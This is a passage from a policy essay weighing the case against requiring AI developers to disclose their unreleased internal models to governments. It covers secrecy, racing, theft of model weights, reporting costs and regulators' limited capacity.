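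Biological laboratories are the clearest precedent for overseeing AI models before they are sold. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay by Acharya and Delaney in AI Frontiers, notes that laboratories handling dangerous pathogens are subject to oversight even if they have nothing to sell. The comparison is limited, because regulators can list dangerous organisms by name, but nobody knows exactly what a new model can do until someone tests it.

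### The case against wider disclosure

Disclosure could expose company secrets, such as the timing of a training run. Kwon and Casper mention that these can leak from a government through transparency laws as well as through break-ins. Disclosure could also speed up the race between companies, because a company that sees a rival move computing power from customers to internal research may do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only rough or delayed figures and keeping the details confidential. This would protect technical methods well but do less to prevent racing, because a company's lead is both the figure forecasters most want to know and the one most likely to alarm competitors. However, Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some evidence of this kind, so an additional rough figure might not change much.

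Government files on unreleased models would also attract foreign spies. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, Covino and Delaney see the theft of such models as the real risk to American interests. AI Frontiers adds that a thief who waits for a model's release gets one that is already months old. There is reason to doubt the government's security, because in July 2025 an employee of its Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

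Acharya and Delaney still want the government more involved. They argue that no company can match the government's expertise in defending against foreign states, and that the government could share intelligence and stage practice attacks. A regulator can also learn about a teacher model without having a copy. Giving officials the model weights, which the federal bill would let them demand, would create a much bigger target for attackers than a written report or an inspection on the company's premises.

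Reporting could slow safety research by taking up the time of the few people who understand the models. It could also discourage companies from examining themselves closely, since they would have to disclose whatever they found. Delaney and colleagues try to limit the work by letting developers reuse recent tests and ignore minor changes, such as adding a single tool. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come from setting up the system, but they haven't estimated it. Confidentiality would reduce the damage that honest self-examination could do to a company's reputation. A compulsory minimum set of tests would help more, because companies could no longer avoid bad results by not testing.

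Outsiders might also learn less from disclosure than they hope. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* reports that inside information moderately changed some AI company employees' views on misalignment but made little difference to others. The same post expresses regret that outsiders didn't know how good GPT-4 was after OpenAI finished pretraining it, about seven months before release. This is a reason for developers to first disclose how far their unreleased models are ahead of their released ones.

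The most serious objection is that governments lack technical expertise and regulatory capacity in this area, as Ball and Ramakrishnan say. Collecting a 100-page report that no official can understand may do harm, because the public will assume that somebody is keeping watch. But there are only a handful of companies to cover, so a small expert team could do a good deal, and outside evaluators could help it. Until an AI regulator has built up its expertise, it makes sense to require a few answers that officials can check and leave long reports for later.

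Rules for internal models could also push a company to release one too early. AI Frontiers calls the months before release an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders can use a new model to fix software flaws before attackers get access to it. If internal use becomes expensive or embarrassing, a company may shorten this period. Delaney and colleagues' trigger adds to this incentive because it covers only models riskier than anything the developer has released, so the developer could stop reporting on the teacher model by releasing it. The developer might save little, because a release brings its own duties and staff versions with fewer safeguards would still need reports. Lawmakers could remove the incentive by keeping the internal duties in force after release.

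Publishing the teacher's lead could create a different kind of pressure, from customers and investors who learn that the company is holding back a better model. The developer could ease this pressure by reporting the lead to a regulator at once and to the public a few months later, but forecasters would then get an outdated figure.
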